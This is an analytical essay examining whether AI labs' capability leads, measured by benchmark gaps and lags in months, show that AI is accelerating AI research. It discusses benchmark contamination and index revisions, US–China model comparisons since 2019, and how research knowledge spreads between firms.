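A milder problem affects the bottom of the scale. yaroslavvb used one version of the Intelligence Index for all models, old and new, which keeps the scores comparable. But the tests are so hard for models from 2023 and early 2024 that the order of those models is partly noise. For example, Solar Mini scored above several stronger open models of its time, and yaroslavvb had to exclude it by hand.

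Ceilings and floors distort the gap more than the lag. The lag depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, so stretching or squeezing part of the scale doesn't change it unless the order changes. As models approach a ceiling, the gap shrinks first. Very close to the ceiling, the order becomes unreliable and a follower can match last month's leader by luck, so the lag shrinks too.

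*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) illustrates the difference between the order of models on a scale and the spacing between them. Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI services of a given quality were getting cheaper. Some benchmarks were flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving those out barely changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 would mean no change. But it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, against a main estimate of a 0.73-point fall. A gap in points also depends on those distances, so it can be wrong even when the ranking is stable.

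Contamination is at least sometimes accidental, but labs can also tune their models to tests they know. If followers do this more than leaders, the lead looks smaller than it is. scaling01 suspects something like this with the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis also worries about gaming. The share of the index made up of tests with hidden questions or answers rose from 20% in June 2026 to 40% in early September and 60% in late October.

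Nobody has shown how much of the measured lead this accounts for, and American labs can train for known tests too. Developers' own comparisons deserve particular caution. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none tested serious mathematics or safety-relevant subjects such as biology.

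Even with good tests, the result depends on how long the testers let each model think. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the October index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so Opus 5.5 led it only at settings near the highest. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 would have been 11 points behind.

### Which skills to compare

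A follower can be level with the leader in one subject and far behind in another. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the lag in cybersecurity alone, based on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The month before, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

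Both lags are longer than the four months for general capability. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the general study ended in May and the open models could have fallen further behind by the autumn. But a single model's lag can vary at least as much between subjects in the same week. In July scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

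The average then depends on which subjects an index contains. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 5.3 months behind on the ECI. scaling01 prefers the ECI, arguing that tests of agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Intelligence Index and that its makers choose the weights by hand.

The skills that matter for AI research are those that make a lab's own researchers faster, and neither average quite measures them. Writing efficient kernels is one such skill, because it lets a team run more experiments on the same chips. A follower that is five months behind overall may have almost no lag in a skill like that. Its own models would then help it more than the headline lead suggests, which weakens the assumption that followers miss out on the speed-up.

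### The October 2026 revision

Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall in the Artificial Analysis rankings shows several of these problems at once. Shortly before version 5 of the index came out, the model had 55 points and ranked fourth out of 215 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It was three points behind the leader. On version 5, released on October 27, it had 46 points and was 12 behind the leader, with at least six models ranked above it.

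Artificial Analysis had removed three tests, added two and replaced three others with new versions. One added test, FrontierCode 2.0, consists of coding tasks in real software projects, and a model gets credit only if the project's maintainers would accept its change. The other, Terminal-Bench-Science, consists of research tasks that a model has to carry out on the command line. The new versions included HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of expert exam questions, and a harder selection from the physics test CritPt.

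Multiplying the difference in published scores on each test by the test's weight gives that test's contribution to Claude Opus 5.5's 12-point lead.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
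| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

(Artificial Analysis gives no separate FrontierCode score for Kimi, but it counts Kimi as an open-weight model, and the best open-weight model scored 28%.) These four tests, all new or revised, make up half of the index and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis kept from the previous version of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model.

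Kimi trails on FrontierCode and CritPt, which are private, but its two largest deficits are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not private according to Artificial Analysis's published list of tests. The scores therefore only partly support the idea that Kimi did well on the old index by training for its public tests, and did worse on the new one because it includes private tests. Kimi may be weaker at science and expert knowledge than at the tasks that filled the old index. Training for familiar tests could still have contributed to the deficits, since nobody had had long to prepare for Terminal-Bench-Science.

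Three points and 12 points are both correct averages, but of different sets of tests. If the new set is closer to what matters, the lead was already larger than three points before October, and the older figures were too low as well. In that case the revision gives a better estimate of the lead's size but no evidence about its growth.

By early December the gap had reached the 18 points that Qi reported, 15 more than just before the revision. The change of tests added nine of those 15 points. The other six came afterwards, mainly from the release of stronger American models, which also explains part of Kimi's fall to twelfth place. Only those six points could be a sign of faster research, and they cover about six weeks in which Moonshot had no new flagship in the ranking.

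Smaller revisions can cause the same confusion. On June 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. A week later it introduced version 4.1 of the index, on which the same model scored 60. Comparing the June 9 score with a follower's score from late June would have overstated the gap by nearly five points.

Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs with their scores, avoids this by storing each version's results separately and dating every update. If a model has no score on the new version, its field stays empty. Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

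## How the lead has moved since 2019

Whether the lead in late 2026 is unusual depends on how much leads changed in earlier years, when AI could hardly have been speeding up research. No single measure covers the whole period since 2019, so the record has to combine several.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. By August, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion. Judged by size, which is the simplest comparison but a crude guide to capability, OpenAI's lead lasted about six months.

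GPT-3, released in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, went unmatched for longer. AI21 Labs released an English-language model of about the same size 15 months later, in August 2021. The earliest scores in Epoch AI's long-run ECI data are from December 2021, when Google's GLaM scored 109. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 104.6. By score, then, GPT-3's lead lasted about a year and a half. But DeepMind had finished training Gopher, which scored close to InstructGPT, around the end of 2020 and kept it unpublished for a year, so the lead was much shorter if unpublished models are counted.

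When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it led the best model from any other lab, Google's unreleased PaLM, by 11 points in the same data. No other lab passed it until Claude 3 Opus came out eleven and a half months later, in February 2024. In Epoch AI's more recent data, from September 2026, Claude 3 Opus has 126.5 points and GPT-4 has 126.2. The lead had already shrunk to five points by August 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 218 days before releasing it, so its private lead at the start of 2023 was larger than its public one.

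### Near-parity in 2024, then reasoning models

The ranking site Arena instead rates models by popular vote. Visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. Under the usual formula, a model rated *d* points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, uses these ratings to track how several leads have changed since 2023.

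In early 2023 OpenAI had 1,322 points and Google 1,117, which implies that people would prefer OpenAI's model to Google's about 76% of the time. By March 2026 fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies.

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones nearly disappeared and then grew again. In May 2023 GPT-4 was 174 points ahead of the best open model, Vicuna-13B. By August 2024, after Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, the gap was seven points, which is close to even odds. The gap was also small on the ECI, where Llama scored 129 and the best closed model 130. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. It and later closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro widened the gap again, and it was 49 points in March 2026.

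Stanford HAI describes this 49-point gap as having "reopened" and the American lead over China, 39 points in the same month, as having "effectively closed". By the formula, a 49-point lead means winning 57% of votes and a 39-point lead means winning 56%, so the different descriptions mostly reflect where each gap started. HAI's report also converts 49 points to 3.4%, but the zero of the Arena scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of a rating has no clear meaning.

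DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first open-weight reasoning model to come close to the frontier. In February it was five Arena points behind OpenAI's o1. The table compares the best American and Chinese scores on seven dates, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The lags are backward-looking.

| Date | Newest model | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
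|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 125.3 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| December 17, 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 129.1 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 142.7 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 139.7 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| July 25, 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 147.5 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 151.0 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

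In the second half of 2024, the gap in points almost tripled while the lag fell from 15 months to six. The best score had barely risen in the year after GPT-4, so in June 2024 even a small gap meant a very long lag. If the best Chinese model had scored one point higher that June, the lag would have been under four months instead of 15.

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that period was American. The 14-month gap probably dates from May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came close to GPT-4's score 14 months after GPT-4's release. The four-month gap fits DeepSeek-R1 if the lag is measured from the latest American model it had overtaken (o1-mini, released in September 2024) rather than from the first one it had not overtaken.

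R1 looks less impressive on other tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* traces the same history on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 overtook o1-preview on the ECI four months after o1-preview's release, but on WeirdML open models had still not matched the first closed reasoning models after eleven months.

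### Kimi K3

The American lead over China began growing again in July 2025 and was nearly 11 points by April 2026. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, much of the press concluded that China had caught up.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (the visible parts of websites). *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) says the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Chow adds that in late 2022 some experts put the lead at three years or more. That was too high if they meant the time China would need to catch up, since DeepSeek-V2 passed GPT-3.5's score in May 2024, 26 months after GPT-3.5's release.

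Kimi K3 was months behind the frontier, not "weeks". Epoch AI's September data put it 5.2 points and 4.4 months behind, a longer lag than DeepSeek-R1 had in January 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and guessed six. He added that this was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now", because the frontier advances further in each.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government AI testing institutes, found that Kimi K3 performs significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, the American institute's data since early 2025 show both American and Chinese models improving, with Chinese models consistently behind.

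There is better evidence of a modest narrowing over the year before Kimi K3. A study by the British institute, reported by NDTV, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a steeper fall, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Their measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, then dropped to 9% in May and 6% in June.

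On the ECI, by contrast, the gap rose to 8.9 points in June, when Claude Fable 5 came out. That was wider than on any day between DeepSeek-R1's release and the end of 2025.

### Leads between the top labs

Among the leading American companies, no lead since GPT-4's has lasted as long. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI held first place for three periods of about six or seven months, starting in September 2024, April 2025 and December 2025. Google led between these periods, for 16 days in April 2025 and for about three weeks at the end of that year. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026.

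The largest public lead in this period was 7.5 points, which OpenAI held over Google when the full o1 was released in December 2024. Five weeks later, DeepSeek had replaced Google as OpenAI's nearest rival.

The data leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which would have interrupted OpenAI's third spell in the lead. scaling01 estimates that it was more than two points ahead of the best OpenAI model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored slightly higher. If AI research assistance had given Anthropic a large private advantage by then, that advantage produced at most a brief public lead.

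### The wider lead of late 2026

In early autumn, the press was still describing a shrinking US lead. Chan and Castillo (2026) reported in September, in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, that China appeared to be erasing the lead, and quoted the researcher Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

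By early December the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Intelligence Index, although half of that came from the change of tests in October. GDPx, a newer benchmark, also shows a wide gap. SemiAnalysis assembled it from 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and AI research itself. On November 26, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%, and another Gemini model was sixth with 10.1%. Every Chinese model on the leaderboard ranked below these, with at most about half of the top score.

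Safety filters block some of the GDPx tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, which probably lowers the two leaders' scores, so the real gap may be even wider. But SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark only on November 1, so it can't show whether the gap has grown over the year.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed chips and a crackdown on distillation. The lag has been that long before. On January 26, 2026, the day before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model was 9.4 months behind on the ECI.

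### Do leads move in cycles?

SemiAnalysis counts three cycles of breakthrough and copying so far, which it calls the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. To measure how long the copying took, it chose benchmarks typical of each era, ran the main open and closed models on them, scaled the scores so that the era's best was 100, and averaged them.

In the first era, Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 in July 2023, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models passed GPT-3.5 Turbo a year later with Llama 3.1-405B. The second era began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.1 points lower, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The third era began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5.

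SemiAnalysis concludes that the time needed to catch up has halved in each era. But three eras is a small sample, and the halving depends on which starting model is chosen. With one choice, the time falls from 8.5 months to 4.8, which is nearly half, but with another it falls only to six.

These times also measure how long a follower takes to reach a fixed target, while the leader keeps improving. When the updated R1 passed o1-preview, OpenAI had already released o3 and was five points ahead on the ECI. So shorter catch-up times show that followers have been getting faster. This could be because copying has become easier, or because AI is speeding up everybody's research.

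The ECI record fits the cycle well for o1. The American lead over China peaked with o1's full release, and 34 days later it had shrunk by more than three-quarters. The widening from July 2025 to April 2026 fits less well, because it built up over nine months and half a dozen American releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, rather than coming from one breakthrough. It is also the first large widening while labs were using coding agents heavily, so it is the best candidate in the record for a case where AI affected research. But scaling01 sees a possible change in trend around Opus 4.5, when agents began to work reliably, and that new kind of product would have opened a gap even without faster research.

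### When progress sped up

If faster progress by the leader normally widened its lead, past speedups should have coincided with wider leads. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates a change in pace more carefully than any other study. It covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that models can complete half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML.

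Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from the slowest, a single straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve only to results up to a given date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

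Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the result leaves the future pace of progress uncertain.

A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setup labs haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where labs can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may have been smaller in other areas.

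The timing makes AI research assistance an unlikely cause. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Epoch AI's earlier estimates put the acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's measure. Anthropic didn't make Claude Code, its coding agent, generally available until May 2025. In METR's trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Models did contribute in that reasoning models are trained on their own attempts at problems, but this is a training method rather than help with research. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, but notes that labs also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

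The pace of the frontier roughly doubled, possibly more, with little help from AI systems doing research. In the long run, this speedup barely showed in the lead. The gap between American and Chinese models was 4.7 points before reasoning models and 2.7 points in July 2025, because Chinese labs had adopted the same approach. This is close to the case in the simple model where both labs speed up, except that in that case the gap in points should have doubled.

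Since then, the frontier has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year up to June 2026, according to Epoch AI's September data. The data show no second acceleration, although labs were handing far more work to AI by the end of that period. An acceleration could have happened but be too small or too recent to detect. The range that Epoch AI would have expected for a new record-setting model in June 2026 was eight points wide.

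### What would be an unusual lead

Over five years, GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 each opened a large lead before coding agents were in wide use. A sudden widening of the lead is therefore weak evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. This is true even of a widening as large as that in the second half of 2024, when the American lead over China grew by about ten points.

Wide leads have rarely lasted. From the start of 2024 to September 2026, the American lead over China went above ten ECI points five times, and each time a Chinese release brought it back down within four weeks. China's lag has not exceeded ten months since DeepSeek-R1. A lead of more than ten points that lasted half a year, or a lag of more than a year, would be a clear break with this record. Among the top American labs, the equivalent would be one company staying ahead for most of a year, or leading by clearly more than o1's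 7.5 points.

These thresholds would detect only a large difference in research speed. In the simple model, if the leader doubled its rate while the follower stayed the same, the lead would rise above ten points in just under four months and stay there. If the leader became 25% faster, the lead would settle at 9.75 points, which is within the normal range. Passing a threshold would rule out only the usual ups and downs of releases as the cause, since a chip shortage in China could also keep the gap open.

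The lead of late 2026 has not lasted long enough to qualify. By early December it had been wide for about six weeks on the Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale from ECI. If the frontier has stayed on its ECI trend, it is now at about 169. The gap would then be under 12 ECI points even if no Chinese lab had improved on Kimi K3 since July, smaller than it was when OpenAI released o1.

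## How research knowledge spreads between labs

Followers have repeatedly closed wide leads, sometimes within weeks, so they must be learning a good deal from the leaders or discovering it themselves. One way to learn is to train on the outputs of a leader's models. The other ways don't require access to the models. Followers read papers, hire people, talk to friends at rival companies, take finished products apart or steal files, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. If ideas spread quickly in these ways, competitors will also benefit from many of the additional ideas a leader finds by using AI.

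### The routes

Papers and code reach the most people. Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace the spread of GPT-3 and similar models. Algorithmic ideas were not much of an obstacle for developers who wanted to build a model like GPT-3, because most of the ideas became public. Cottier also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed but other developers published datasets, smaller models and training software, each of which made the next attempt easier.

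Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Knowledge also spreads when engineers ask each other questions. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that much of the know-how a firm needs is too specialized to have been published. An engineer can redevelop it, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who has it, often at a competitor.

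Outsiders can reverse engineer some of a model's design from the finished product, even when it runs on somebody else's servers. For instance, Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions.

Theft could transfer more in a day than the other routes do in a year. A thief who takes a model's parameters gets its capabilities without the research behind them, while one who takes code and notes gets the methods. In 2022, Rethink Priorities left espionage and staff leaks out of its case studies because neither seemed to have mattered so far. But models were worth far less then, and neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose a successful theft. Outsiders would probably attribute a follower's sudden progress after a theft to its own research.

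The last route is simply knowing that something works, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, the others know that the effort is worthwhile and assign researchers to it.

### How fast ideas leaked in other industries

For a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield obtained data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. They would therefore usually know about a three-year project by its halfway point.

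In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was less than five months behind the American frontier. If the details of American models had taken a year to reach Moonshot, copying them could not explain how close it came. Either AI research leaks faster than industrial research did in the 1980s, or followers work out a lot for themselves, and probably both are true.

A firm that knows what a rival has done still needs time and money to copy it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes his 1981 study with Schwartz and Wagner of how much legal imitation costs and how long it takes. They collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long,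 counting from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product.

Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the time ratio was either below 0.4 or above 1. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that its patents did not disclose. Patents gave limited protection. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and competitors imitated 60% of the patented successes within four years.

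If all research in an industry sped up, leads would get shorter, at least if the time ratio stayed the same. If a product takes its inventor two years and an imitator starts work on launch day, a ratio of 0.7 puts the imitator about 17 months behind. If better tools then halve everyone's development times, the imitator is only about eight and a half months behind.

Mansfield also notes that firms and countries with large research budgets tend to be quick to adopt what others have developed. In his account, firms do research partly so they can respond quickly to rivals. A follower's own research is therefore not really separate from its copying, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other.

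Later economists tried to measure what firms gain from each other's research in general. This is difficult because a firm can learn from a competitor's discovery but may also lose customers to it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguished these effects by measuring separately how close American firms were in technology and in the products they sold. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) applied the method to more firms and extended the data to 2015.

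In the later study, each firm *i* has a list *T*ᵢ of the shares of its patents that fall into each of 426 classes. The closeness of two firms in technology is

(*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| |*T*ⱼ|),

which is 1 if they have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm has all its patents in a single class and another splits its patents evenly between that class and a second one, their closeness is about 0.71. Multiplying every other firm's accumulated research spending by its closeness and adding up the results gives the pool of outside knowledge that a firm can draw on.

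Firms in a booming field might all spend more on research and do well without learning from one another. Both studies therefore looked at changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. If a firm does better after a tax change leads its technological neighbours to do more research, it probably learned from them.

Bloom and colleagues found that what other firms gain from the knowledge a firm's research produces outweighs the business they lose to that firm, and that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Lucking and colleagues estimated the return at 58% for society and 14% for the firm, and found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

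AI labs use similar techniques and sell to the same customers, so they should both learn a lot from each other's research and lose many sales to it. Only the knowledge gained affects a follower's test scores directly, although lost sales eventually mean less money for chips. The size of that gain in points is hard to estimate. Epoch AI cites an estimate that if firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value isn't capability, but an effect of that size seems too small to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

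### Two waits for a GPT-3

How long a lab needs to catch up depends heavily on what it already has. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came out 23 months after the paper.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Apparently they had not realized how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size, until they read OpenAI's papers. Rethink Priorities guesses that without those papers, about six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either the scaling trends or a model as capable as GPT-3, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Six months is longer than Kimi K3's entire lag in 2026, so one company's decision about when to publish evidently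 can matter as much as quite a large difference in research speed.

Estimates suggest that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both labs seem to have waited partly because they did not want others to have such models soon.

For developers with fewer resources, the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of people with experience of training at that scale. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022, even though OpenAI's description of its method was public. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing, including experiments, cost about $6 million for Meta's copy, OPT-175B, and $49 million for GPT-3, a ratio of 0.12. Meta seems to have saved a much larger share of the original cost than Mansfield's imitators did. Most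 of that saving probably came from waiting, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used.

### AlphaFold 2 and o1

In December 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, at CASP14, the field's regular blind test. It was far more accurate than any other system there, but DeepMind described its design only in outline. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features that were known at the time. Two of them were that the network worked on the protein's sequence and a map of distances between its parts at the same time, passing information between them, and that DeepMind had trained the whole system as one piece.

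DeepMind had not published its method, so Baek and colleagues, most of them academics, tested different combinations of these features to find out how the parts of the network should exchange information. They then added their own idea, a third track that worked on the three-dimensional coordinates throughout. Their system, RoseTTAFold, beat every CASP14 entrant except AlphaFold 2. Its paper came out on July 15, 2021, the same day as DeepMind's.

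UW Medicine's press office wrote in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. That is a little generous, since Epoch AI, reading the scores off a chart, gets about 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may explain some of the difference. Their machines lacked the memory to train on whole large proteins, so they trained on pieces of up to 260 amino acids.

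Seven months is impressive for a team working from an outline, but this team had relevant experience. Its leader's group had come second at CASP14, so it could tell which parts of DeepMind's talk mattered, much as DeepMind had been ready to act on GPT-3.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1-preview, but DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after it. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

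Those 130 days probably understate how long it takes to copy an unfamiliar idea, because reasoning models were already a familiar one. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI had already published research on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and had hired Noam Brown, both of which pointed towards reasoning models. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek was further behind than the release dates suggest.

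Epoch AI has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is right, Anthropic spent most of that time turning the idea into a product rather than learning it.

### Does copying cancel a speed-up?

Each of these cases concerns one big advance, but a leader whose research had sped up would make such advances more often. Suppose competitors need six months to copy an advance. If the leader makes one a year, competitors are level with it for half of each year. If it makes one every three months, they are always two advances behind, even though they still copy each one in six months.

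The same reasoning applies to steady progress. A follower has to work out the leader's method and then train a model with it. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for the training run. The table's figure of two months for working out the method is invented. A follower that copies everything after a fixed delay is always behind by that delay, and the gap in points equals the leader's gains during it.

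| Case | Months to work out the method | Months to train | Leader's gain (points a year) | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Leader doubles its rate | 2 | 3 | 30 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Leader doubles its rate, AI helps the follower copy | 1 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| No speed-up, leader publishes less | 4 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 8.8 |

If followers can copy everything, a speed-up in the leading labs' research doesn't lengthen the followers' lag, but it still widens the gap in points. AI that helped with the copying would shorten the lag, but not below the three months that training takes.

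The assumption that followers can copy everything is weak, because copying takes researchers and chips. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to run many experiments despite other labs' discoveries. Suppose a follower can rebuild 12 new methods a year. It can keep up with a leader that finds 10, but if the leader starts finding 20, the follower falls eight methods further behind each year. The follower could skip the least useful methods, and AI assistance might let it rebuild more than 12, so the real loss would be smaller than this count implies.

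The spread of knowledge between labs is the main weakness in the case for inferring a speed-up from the lag. A speed-up at the leading lab lengthens its followers' lag only if the leader produces more than they can absorb. DeepMind in 2020 had spare capacity and needed only the idea, while EleutherAI had the idea but lacked nearly everything else. The top American labs today resemble DeepMind, so a speed-up at one of them could easily leave the others' lag unchanged. Chinese labs fall between DeepMind and EleutherAI, so their lag is more likely to grow.

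### What leaders learn from followers

Ideas also travel from followers to leaders. DeepSeek developed and published GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the others. According to Epoch AI, large labs still follow the academic literature to find such ideas. Open models are especially easy to learn from.

It's unclear how much the leaders gain from smaller labs' research. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research benefits others less, because such firms tend to work in technological niches. DeepSeek and Moonshot are small next to Google but work on the same problems, so the finding may not apply to them. Still, Epoch AI observes that many of the most notable advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most computing power.

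A leader may gain more from a method than the lab that invented it, because some methods save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A follower that published such a method could end up further behind than if it had kept it secret.

### Secrecy and hiring

If leaders publish less while followers keep publishing, ideas flow mostly from followers to leaders, and the lead widens even without any speed-up in research. In the last row of the table, the leader's secrecy delays the follower by two extra months and adds 2.5 points to the gap. The gap would grow by the same amount if the leader published as before but became 40% faster.

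Leading labs have clearly become more secretive since GPT-3. In 2022, Rethink Priorities was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their language models, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method. Secrecy could explain a lead that widened in 2025 and 2026 only if the leaders became more secretive again in those years, and it is harder to tell whether they did. Counting their papers wouldn't settle the question, because a count leaves out the results they chose not to publish.

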